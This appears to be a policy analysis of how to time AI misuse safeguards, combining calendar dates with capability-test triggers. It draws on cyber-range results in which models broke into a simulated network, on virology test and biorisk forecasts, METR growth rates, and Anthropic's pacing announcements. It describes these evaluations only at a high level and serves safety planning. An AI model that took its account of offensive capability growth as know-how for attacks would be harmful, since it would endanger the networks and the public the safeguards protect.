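AISI then made its own forecast, which proved wrong within the year. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network without the planted attack path of its earlier tests. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing in September, succeeded in every run it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the summer, failed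 every time.

This forecast depended on both how fast models would improve and how hard the test was, and AISI may have been wrong about both. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. The network also had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off some Windows protections for technical reasons. The test was therefore easier than its builders intended. Even so, AISI's staff didn't expect models to get in by conducting original security research, which they had not seen models do in earlier tests.

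The results look like a sudden jump, from no successful runs to all runs succeeding in one generation of models. A pass-or-fail test exaggerates the jump, because a model that gets most of the way in fails just like one that makes no progress. Time and cost changed less abruptly. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Forecasting has continued since the failed prediction. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to have this capability during 2027. If they trail GPT-6 Astra by the four to seven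 months that AISI measured in July, they will have it between January and April. A hospital that treats "during 2027" as an end-of-year deadline could be at least eight months late.

### Biology

The largest known forecasting error concerns the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of how to fix problems in virology experiments. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters on when AI would do as well on the test as the best of five teams of virologists. Most thought this would happen only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey (Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*).

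The forecasters were well qualified. Over three quarters of the experts had a doctorate, and 59 percent had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The generalists were chosen for their accurate forecasts in geopolitical tournaments. But knowing how hard virology is may not help much in predicting how fast AI will improve at answering virology questions.

The mistake matters because the experts had linked the test to danger. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths was 0.3 percent, but they put it at 1.5 percent if AI matched the top team on the test. By their own estimates, they should have planned for five times their baseline risk about five years sooner than most of them expected.

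The experts may also have been wrong about this link. The laboratory trial described earlier, which took place that summer, found no clear benefit for novices. The trial was small, but it gives some reason to think that matching virologists on a test is further from the harm threshold than the experts assumed. If so, they expected the test result much too late but also overestimated the danger it would bring, and these errors partly cancel out.

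AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as they were with only the internet (Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*). This task falls somewhere between the written test and the trial. Answering questions, writing a plan and carrying it out are different skills, and AI may speed them up at different times.

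Scores on written biology tests and the practical help a model gives may grow at different rates. Evaluators can put the same questions to a new model within days of its release, so they can follow test scores closely. But a single trial measures practical help at only one point in time, and someone would have to repeat it with newer models to find the growth rate. Until someone does, a planner who needs a doubling time for biology has to take one from written tests or from another field, such as coding, and should treat the resulting date as a rough guess.

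### General capability

The record for software tasks is longer, but it supports several growth rates. METR (2026) found that its 50 percent time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Six doublings would take 39 months at the rate since 2019 and 17 months at the rate since 2024. A forecaster can defend either rate, because a longer span of data averages out chance variation between models, while a shorter one picks up changes sooner but relies on fewer models.

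Growth estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. With the new set, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although no model had changed. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and that of GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. For a forecast six doublings ahead, this revision alone moves the date about seven months earlier.

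Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. Early in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw fairly compelling arguments that AI would progress very quickly that year. Greenblatt (2025) explains in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that this could have meant models that do eight-hour tasks by August. GPT-5 came out that month and could do tasks of about three and a half hours, by METR's later estimate. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps. Models probably reached eight hours around February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, about half a year later than in the fast scenario.

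Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. Judging by METR's later study of Anthropic, this was probably too low. A year before making that forecast, Greenblatt, a careful forecaster, had taken seriously a pace that proved too fast.

The median forecast for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, also moved later between 2025 and 2026. The 2025 forecast has not yet been proven wrong, but by 2026 the same community would have considered a date based on it too early.

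#### Whether growth is speeding up

METR's 11-week study of Anthropic is the strongest evidence for an accelerating curve. It found a 1.9-fold speed-up (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). If that speed-up applied to a threshold 48 months away at the old pace, the threshold would be reached in month 25, or between month 17 and month 32 across the interval.

METR thinks the true speed-up in well-defined tasks could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index uses tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate the gain. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal. But the estimate would be too low for the future if AI takes over more of the research and speeds it up further.

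The apparent shape of the growth curve also depends on which models a forecaster can see. Forecasters with data only on public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that growth had otherwise continued at its old rate. thezvi points out that this argument fails once METR's data on unreleased models are included. Most planners don't have such data, so for months they may mistake an acceleration for a one-off jump.

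How long the acceleration will last depends on its cause. METR estimates that around 80 percent of the acceleration comes from using AI in research. It is very unsure of that number, but confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If spending is the main cause, growth should slow when companies can no longer increase their budgets so quickly. But if the main cause is AI, each improvement may help bring about the next, and a date based on steady growth would become less reliable every year.

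### Benchmarks and real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks benchmark trends overstate what AI can do in real research. He relies on figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how often their models succeed at such work inside the companies. Google's models could do tasks of about nine minutes with 80 percent success, and OpenAI's could do tasks of about 16 minutes at the same rate. Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he adjusted it for unclear or unsolvable requests and faulty tools.

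Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100. Naam doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no data from real work when they made their projections. He also notes that they had expected some gap. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in the field might need only a tenth of the time.

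The effect on a forecast date depends on whether the gap is constant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If real tasks trail benchmark tasks by five doublings, and both double every four months, every level of real capability arrives 20 months later than the benchmark suggests. That would be an error in the threshold, which a planner could correct once. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real task length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If this continues, the assumed growth rate is wrong, and the error in the dates will grow with the length of the forecast.

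METR had conceded part of this before Naam's essay. It wrote on its results page that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work and that models do worse on messier ones. Performance also drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of letting a computer score it (METR). The two sides mostly agree that the gap exists and differ more on how reassuring it should be.

There are reasons not to rely on it too heavily. Four months of data from one company is a short record for estimating a growth rate, and the tasks that researchers give AI may get harder as they learn to trust it, which would hide some of the progress. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, where METR measured the acceleration.

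The gap may also differ between misuse domains. Improving an AI model takes judgement about which ideas are worth trying, and it can take a long time to learn whether the choice was good. An attacker trying to get an administrator's password finds out at once whether the attempt worked, and models have improved fastest on tasks with such quick feedback. Zero Energy was only a simulation, but the models had to find their own way in. Naam's criticism therefore seems stronger for AI research, and perhaps for laboratory biology, than for cyberattacks.

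### Setting a date without knowing the rate

Given this record, a planner can use several growth rates instead of one. The table shows when capability would cross a threshold six doublings away at the rates that AISI, Lyptus and METR measured. The tasks and success rates differ between rows, so the table gives only a rough range, and the rows are not equally good forecasts for any one domain.

| Measure | Doubling time | Threshold reached |
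|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, cyber, since 2019 | 9.8 months | month 59 |
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | month 48 |
| METR, software, since 2019 | 6.5 months | month 39 |
| Lyptus, cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | month 34 |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | month 28 |
| METR, software, since 2023 | 4.3 months | month 26 |
| METR, software, since 2024 | 2.9 months | month 17 |

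A safeguard due in month 34, the middle of the table, would be six months late at AISI's February rate and 17 months late at METR's fastest. If being late is much worse than being early, the date should come from the fast end of the range.

The fast case has to allow for surprises. In February 2026 a planner might have taken AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months as the fastest rate worth considering, but two models exceeded that rate within about three months. For cyber, a three-month doubling time seems reasonable for the fast case at the end of 2026, which puts the date at month 18. If Naam is right about how slowly real capability grows, a safeguard built for that date may be years early.

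#### How often to re-estimate

A forecast needs to be revisited whatever range it uses. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years" (Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026)). In December the NCSC told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

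The interval between reviews can determine whether a safeguard is late. Suppose a planner expects capability to double every eight months, but it actually doubles every 4.7 months and reaches the threshold in month 28. Test results are three months old when they reach the planner, and the safeguard takes nine months to build. To avoid reacting to noise, the planner changes the safeguard's date only when capability is at least one doubling ahead of the forecast.

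At a review in month 12, the latest results are from month 9 and show capability 0.8 doublings ahead, so the planner does nothing. With reviews every six months, the next one comes in month 18, when the results show capability 1.3 doublings ahead. The planner starts work at once and finishes in month 27, just in time. With yearly reviews, the planner starts in month 24 and finishes in month 33, almost five months late. With reviews every three months, the planner would have started in month 15 and finished with four months to spare.

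More frequent reviews help only if their results are comparable. METR's estimate of the growth rate changed by a fifth when it changed its tasks, so part of the difference between an old score for GPT-4 and a new one for GPT-5 would have come from the new tasks. When evaluators change a test, they should rerun some older models on the new version, as METR did with 14. They also need to report results with larger token budgets alongside the comparable ones, since attackers won't keep to AISI's limit.

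Planners can also decide beforehand how a result will change the date. While the laboratory trial was under way, its organisers asked the Forecasting Research Institute to survey 30 top forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Participants were to predict the outcome and record how different outcomes would change their forecasts of biological risk (Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). A planner could do the same with growth rates, for example by publishing in January the dates that would follow from doubling times of three, five and eight months. In July, people could still argue about which rate the tests support, but a company that dislikes the earlier date would find it harder to argue that faster growth shouldn't change the schedule.

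## Schedules that combine dates and triggers

A planner who moves a deadline after seeing new test results is combining dates with triggers. Companies and governments can also plan to combine them from the start. The table shows four ways to do this, using the filters against weapons advice as an example.

| Combination | Example | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger with a backstop date | The filters start when tests show that a model can help a novice, or on 1 January 2027 if that comes first | A test that never detects the capability |
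| Preparation by a date, activation by a trigger | The developer builds the filters by 1 January 2027 and switches them on when a test result requires it | A safeguard that takes too long to build |
| Trigger that starts a fixed clock | The filters must work within six months of the test result | A response that drags on after the trigger has fired |
| Tests at set intervals | Evaluators test the best model every three months | A capability that nobody has looked for |

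### Adding a backstop date

In the worked example, one planner set a date of month 42 and another set a trigger at 4.5 doublings. Suppose they merge their schedules, so that the filters start working in month 42 unless the trigger has already put them into operation.

| Doubling time | If the tests work | If the tests never detect the capability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months late | 18 months late |
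| 4.7 months | 5 months late | 13.8 months late |
| 8 months | 6 months early | 6 months early |
| 12 months | 30 months early | 30 months early |

If the tests work, the merged schedule starts the filters at the trigger or the backstop date, whichever comes first. When growth is fast, with a doubling time of 4.7 months, the trigger starts them around month 33. That is almost nine months before the backstop date but still five months late. When growth is slower, with a doubling time of 12 months, the backstop date starts the filters 24 months sooner than the trigger would have.

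So the backstop date is useless against fast growth. It is insurance against a test that never detects the capability.

The filters take nine months to build, so work must begin by month 33 even if no test has given cause for concern. If the schedule lists only month 42, a developer may wait for the trigger and then have too little time left to build the filters.

An earlier backstop date protects the public better if the tests fail, but it can start the filters before they are needed. This example uses the safer trigger, at three doublings, and the same probabilities as before for the four doubling times (10, 20, 45 and 25 percent). If the tests never detect the capability, a backstop at month 42 leaves the public unprotected for 4.6 months on average, compared with one month for a backstop at month 30. But if the tests work, moving the date from month 42 to month 30 makes the filters start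 5.7 months sooner on average, usually for no benefit. A planner who distrusts the tests should accept that earlier start. A backstop at month 24 would be early enough for the fastest plausible growth, so the trigger would matter only if growth were faster still.

### Building early and activating late

A more useful combination splits the lead time, as the SL5 task force proposes for the security of model weights. Suppose building the filters takes eight of the nine months and activating them takes one. The developer starts building by month 10 to finish by month 18, and activates the filters only when evaluators have established that a model has reached the trigger level of 4.5 doublings. If capability doubles every four months, models reach that level in month 18, evaluators establish this in month 21, and the filters work in month 22, two months before models reach the harm threshold.

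| Doubling time | Split lead time | Trigger at 3 doublings | Date at month 24 | Time the finished filters wait under the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months early | on time | on time | 3 months |
| 4.7 months | 3 months early | 2.1 months early | 4.2 months early | 6 months |
| 8 months | 8 months early | 12 months early | 24 months early | 21 months |
| 12 months | 14 months early | 24 months early | 48 months early | 39 months |

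The split schedule is on time in every case, and when growth is slow it blocks legitimate research for much less time than the other two schedules. It uses the same trigger as the schedule that finished the filters six months late in the fastest case because building had to wait for the trigger.

The timing condition now has two parts:

building finished by ≤ D / g − activation time

margin ≥ g × (m + activation time)

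In the fastest case, the developer has to finish building by month 23 and needs a margin of one doubling. The planner's margin of 1.5 doublings leaves half a doubling for jumps and test errors. The larger allowances used earlier were one doubling for a jump and half a doubling for test error. With those, the margin would have to be 2.5 doublings, compared with 4.5 when the lead time isn't split, and the developer would have to finish building by month 17.

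Development projects often run late. In the fastest case, the work can finish up to five months late and the filters will still start on time. If it finishes six months late, in month 24, the filters start in month 25, one month late. In the slower cases, this delay makes no difference because the filters would have sat unused until the trigger anyway.

A month is also optimistic for activation if nobody has practised it. Staff have to handle complaints from blocked customers and decide who gets an exemption. If activation takes four months instead of one, the filters are a month late in the fastest case even though the developer built them on time. Drills would reveal the delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) commits the company to running exercises for several such scenarios, including a pause in training after a model reaches a threshold.

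Anthropic's roadmap now follows roughly this pattern. Most of its preparation has target dates, while some protections depend on a finding about a model. Anthropic will extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses "if and when" it determines that a model could help expert teams make chemical or biological weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. It has also begun using some of the controls for isolated networks, but it hasn't promised to finish by any date or said which test result would require it to.

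A developer can also start building safeguards at a lower trigger instead of on a set date. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic treated the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours as a checkpoint, and aimed to have its ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached it. In the worked example, the developer could start building when evaluators establish that models can do eight-hour tasks and activate the filters at 23-hour tasks. With a doubling time of 12 months, the filters would then be finished 10 months before they were needed, instead of 39. In the fastest case, they would be finished just in time. However, the developer would rely on the tests twice, and a test that misses the checkpoint would delay everything after it.

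When a safeguard isn't ready, a developer may use a cruder one in the meantime. Anthropic listed some that it could apply quickly, such as blocking a model's responses or switching users to a weaker model in a particular field. A developer could block nearly all biology questions for two months while it finishes a more precise filter. The block would be stricter than necessary and would annoy a lot of biologists, but it would avoid a period without protection and give the developer a strong reason to finish the filter quickly.

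### Clocks that start with a trigger

A deadline that runs from the trigger prevents a developer from acknowledging a danger and then delaying its response. But the deadline is fixed in months, while the time a margin measured in doublings provides depends on how fast capability grows. With a margin of 1.5 doublings and a measurement delay of three months, nine months remain after the finding if capability doubles every eight months, but only three if it doubles every four. A legal deadline of six months would leave three months to spare in the slow case and come three months too late in the fast one.

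Legislators could let the deadline depend on how fast capability is growing. By the time the trigger fires, evaluators have watched capability double four or five times, so they can estimate its growth rate much better than the original planner could. Such a deadline would at least stop a developer from using six months when only three are available. It would not help a developer who can't build the safeguard in three months, which is another reason to do the slow work beforehand.

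#### Anthropic's 14-day wait

A trigger can also start a fixed waiting period. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait across the whole industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency extend it substantially.

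At a doubling time of four months, 14 days is about an eighth of a doubling, and 60 to 90 days is between half and three quarters of one. The delays add up, though, because the waiting period restarts with each new model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the cumulative delay with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. If Anthropic's rule applied throughout a period of rapid AI progress, the median delay would be about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

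Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days. They explain that the effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. They too used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement between the two estimates isn't independent confirmation.

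The mathematician Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that six waits of 14 days would add 84 days if it takes six more generations of models before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI. He thinks the company should stop altogether, and objects that it won't adopt even the 60-day wait unless its competitors do. Lifland also wants a longer wait but sees some value in practising with a short one.

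Practice at withholding a model may be more valuable than the 14-day delay itself, because a company that has never kept its best model from its own researchers doesn't know whether it can. But 14 days is short for safety testing. In 2024 Anthropic allowed about a month for a full assessment and the decision based on it, and METR needs at least one to two weeks for a standard measurement alone. A 60-day delay would leave about a month to act on the results.

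An announced countdown ends on a fixed day, regardless of what anyone finds in the meantime. The cautious way to combine a date with a trigger is to require a safeguard when either one arrives, and to permit something risky only after both have. For example, a developer may use a model only once 14 days have passed and the tests are finished.

#### The delay in pre-training

Anthropic's other announcement that day came closer to combining a date with a trigger. It moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. The Straits Times reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

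Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The safety gain is a separate question. Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If he is roughly right, the safety benefit has to come almost entirely from the security work rather than the extra time.

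Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. Its author believes something was delayed, because the company had already told investors in an October document about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But only Anthropic decides when its progress is satisfactory. Dates lose the advantage of being easy for outsiders to check when both the date and the event are internal.

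### Tests at set intervals

A trigger takes effect only if someone runs the test, so a good trigger-based schedule also sets dates for testing. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

It aimed for a buffer of six times the effective compute between the trigger level, at which a test would come back positive, and the level it was worried about. Suppose a model passes the trigger level just after one round of tests. By the next round its effective compute is four times as high, and another 50% growth would use up the buffer. If the training run uses computing power at a constant rate, and this round comes four months into the run, evaluators have two months to finish their work.

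Nobody could check that the buffer was sixfold, because that would require knowing how much computing power separates a model that passes the tests from one that is dangerous. Anthropic planned for errors in both directions. If a test was triggered too soon, the company would pause training, study the model and write new tests. If a model had already exceeded the level of concern, the company would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

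In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but changed the three months to six. It said it used calendar time because it had no measure of how much fine-tuning and better prompting improve a model. Including a month for testing, the longest delay in measuring these improvements rose from about four months to about seven. At a doubling time of four months, seven months is 1.75 doublings, more than the margin of 1.5 in the worked example.

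An interval based on effective compute requires a company that scales up faster to test sooner, while a calendar interval stays the same however fast the company grows. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, so improvements from later training fell mainly under the six-month rule. OpenAI, for one, made most of its progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in later training. The six-month rule therefore had to cover some of the fastest growth.

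To compensate, Anthropic allowed the officer in charge of the policy to order a full assessment at any time and required evaluators to forecast how far the results might improve before the next round. The company admitted that these forecasts were informal and that nobody yet knew how to make them well. With an interval of three months or less, the policy would have depended less on them.

### Adaptive pathways

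Flood planners have more experience with combining dates and triggers. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, adopted the Thames Estuary 2100 plan to protect London from tidal flooding until the end of the century. Because nobody knew how fast the sea would rise, the agency set out several possible sequences of measures, such as raising river walls, improving the Thames Barrier or building a new one. It monitors sea level and other indicators, reviews them every few years, and brings decisions forward if the water rises faster than expected. This approach is known as *adaptive pathways*.

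In such a plan, the trigger level depends on the measured rate of change. Suppose that a new barrier takes 25 years to plan and build (the figures are invented). If the sea rises by 6 millimetres a year, work has to start when the water is 15 centimetres below the highest level the old barrier can handle. If the rate increases to 10 millimetres a year, work has to start when the water is 25 centimetres below that level.

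The same method would have made the trigger in the worked example early enough. Suppose capability doubles every four months instead of the expected eight, and the planner reviews growth in month 12 using results from month 9. By month 9, capability has doubled 2.25 times instead of the expected 1.1 or so. The planner therefore raises the margin from 1.5 doublings to three, which lowers the trigger from 23-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks. Models reach that level in month 12, evaluators confirm this in month 15, and the filters are working in month 24, just in time instead of six months late.

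The Thames plan also shows that planners can bring distant deadlines forward to improve protection. In 2023 the Environment Agency moved the deadline for raising some of the defences upriver of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The plan is weaker evidence about sudden change, because sea level rises by millimetres a year and a flood planner who misses something at one review can usually correct it at the next. In the example above, by contrast, a planner who skipped the review in month 12 and waited until month 24 would have revised the trigger on the day the danger arrived.

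### Cyber and biology

A safeguard should depend more on triggers if there is a quick, reliable test for the dangerous capability or if the capability's growth is uncertain, and more on dates if the safeguard takes a long time to prepare. The table applies these three criteria to the two main misuse domains.

| | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the test | Fairly good: simulated attacks give results within days, though without human defenders, and models soon outgrow them | Poor: written tests are quick but no longer settle the question, and laboratory trials take months and may still be inconclusive |
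| Lead time | Weeks or months to restrict a model's users; a year or more to secure hospital networks | Months for filters, which leading companies already have; probably years for wide screening of DNA orders and new stockpiles |
| Uncertainty of growth | High: AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 to 4.7 months, and two models then exceeded the faster trend | Very high: nobody has measured how fast practical help for novices is growing |
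| Parts that suit a date | Fixing known flaws, replacing old systems, building defensive tools | DNA screening, disease monitoring, protective equipment, the laboratory and volunteers for the next trial |
| Parts that suit a trigger | Limits on who may use a model's full abilities, stricter isolation during tests | Stricter filters and access rules, applied when tests can't rule the danger out |

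In cyber, there is a good case for using triggers for the developer's own safeguards, because evaluators can test every new model quickly and capability growth has been so hard to forecast that any date would be a guess. A hospital can't rely on the same trigger, because its preparations take longer than the warning the trigger gives. It should have a deadline near the early end of the forecasts, and a trigger at a leading company should be used only to move that deadline earlier.

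Even with a good test, a company still has to decide which score should trigger action. In 2024 Anthropic set a formal threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. For cyber, where the tests were better, it promised only an ongoing assessment, with tests before or after a model's release. It thought the right threshold and safeguards were still unclear, partly because the same abilities might help defenders. OpenAI did set cyber levels and acted on them in 2026, which suggests that a company can set a usable threshold if it accepts that the choice will be somewhat arbitrary.

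In biology, a filter should start as soon as tests fail to rule out the danger, and by a set date at the latest in case the tests miss it. Most of the public preparation should have dates. The order in Anthropic's roadmap looks wrong because the company will wait until it finds that a model could help expert teams make exceptionally deadly weapons before it identifies the most worrying routes to such weapons and writes recommendations for detecting and responding to them. Governments would need years to act on some of those recommendations, and much of the writing could be done before a dangerous model exists.

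### Complexity, disputes and upkeep

Schedules that combine dates and triggers are harder to follow and check than schedules that use only one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, less than three years after the first version. It has separate parts for industry recommendations, the roadmap and risk reports, with further rules on timing and outside review. A customer or legislator may have to read all of these to find out when a particular safeguard is due.

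Combining dates and triggers can also add ways for a schedule to fail. A split lead time works only if the developer finishes building on time and the trigger fires on time. If each has a 90 percent chance and the two are independent, both happen 81 percent of the time. A backstop date makes failure less likely, because the filters stay off only if the tests and the deadline both fail. But a company desperate not to fall behind may neglect both its tests and its deadlines, and the backstop would then reduce the risk much less.

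Each added condition can also lead to disputes. Anthropic's 14-day clock starts only for a model that advances the frontier, and the company judges which models do. Safety research is exempt, so someone has to decide whether, for example, a project that makes a model follow instructions more reliably counts as safety or capabilities work. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge this, but that he doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of which projects used the new model. These questions would be harder to settle across an industry. Business Standard points out that there is no common method for determining whether a model can safely help train its successor.

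A developer can avoid some of these disputes. It can record the day training ended and give outside evaluators access to the records. It can publish the calculations behind its schedule, including the growth rate it assumed and the date a different rate would give. It can also decide in advance who will settle disagreements and that the safeguard will stay on until they do, which removes much of the incentive to start one.

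Upkeep is harder to avoid. In the slowest case of the worked example, the finished filters wait more than three years before the developer uses them. By then the models are different, attackers have new methods, and some of the people who built the filters have probably left. Unless someone keeps retraining the filters and testing them against new attacks, activating them could take another eight months of building instead of the planned one month. Anthropic planned to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year after they came into use. Safeguards that are waiting need such a check even more, because the developer can't learn from customers' use or real attacks what has stopped working.

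That cost is a reason to be selective about what to build early. Repairs to a hospital's network help against ordinary criminals immediately, while a specialised filter gives no protection until someone switches it on. Unless the filter takes a long time to build, the developer may do better to prepare the data, staff and tests by a set date and build the final version only when a trigger fires.
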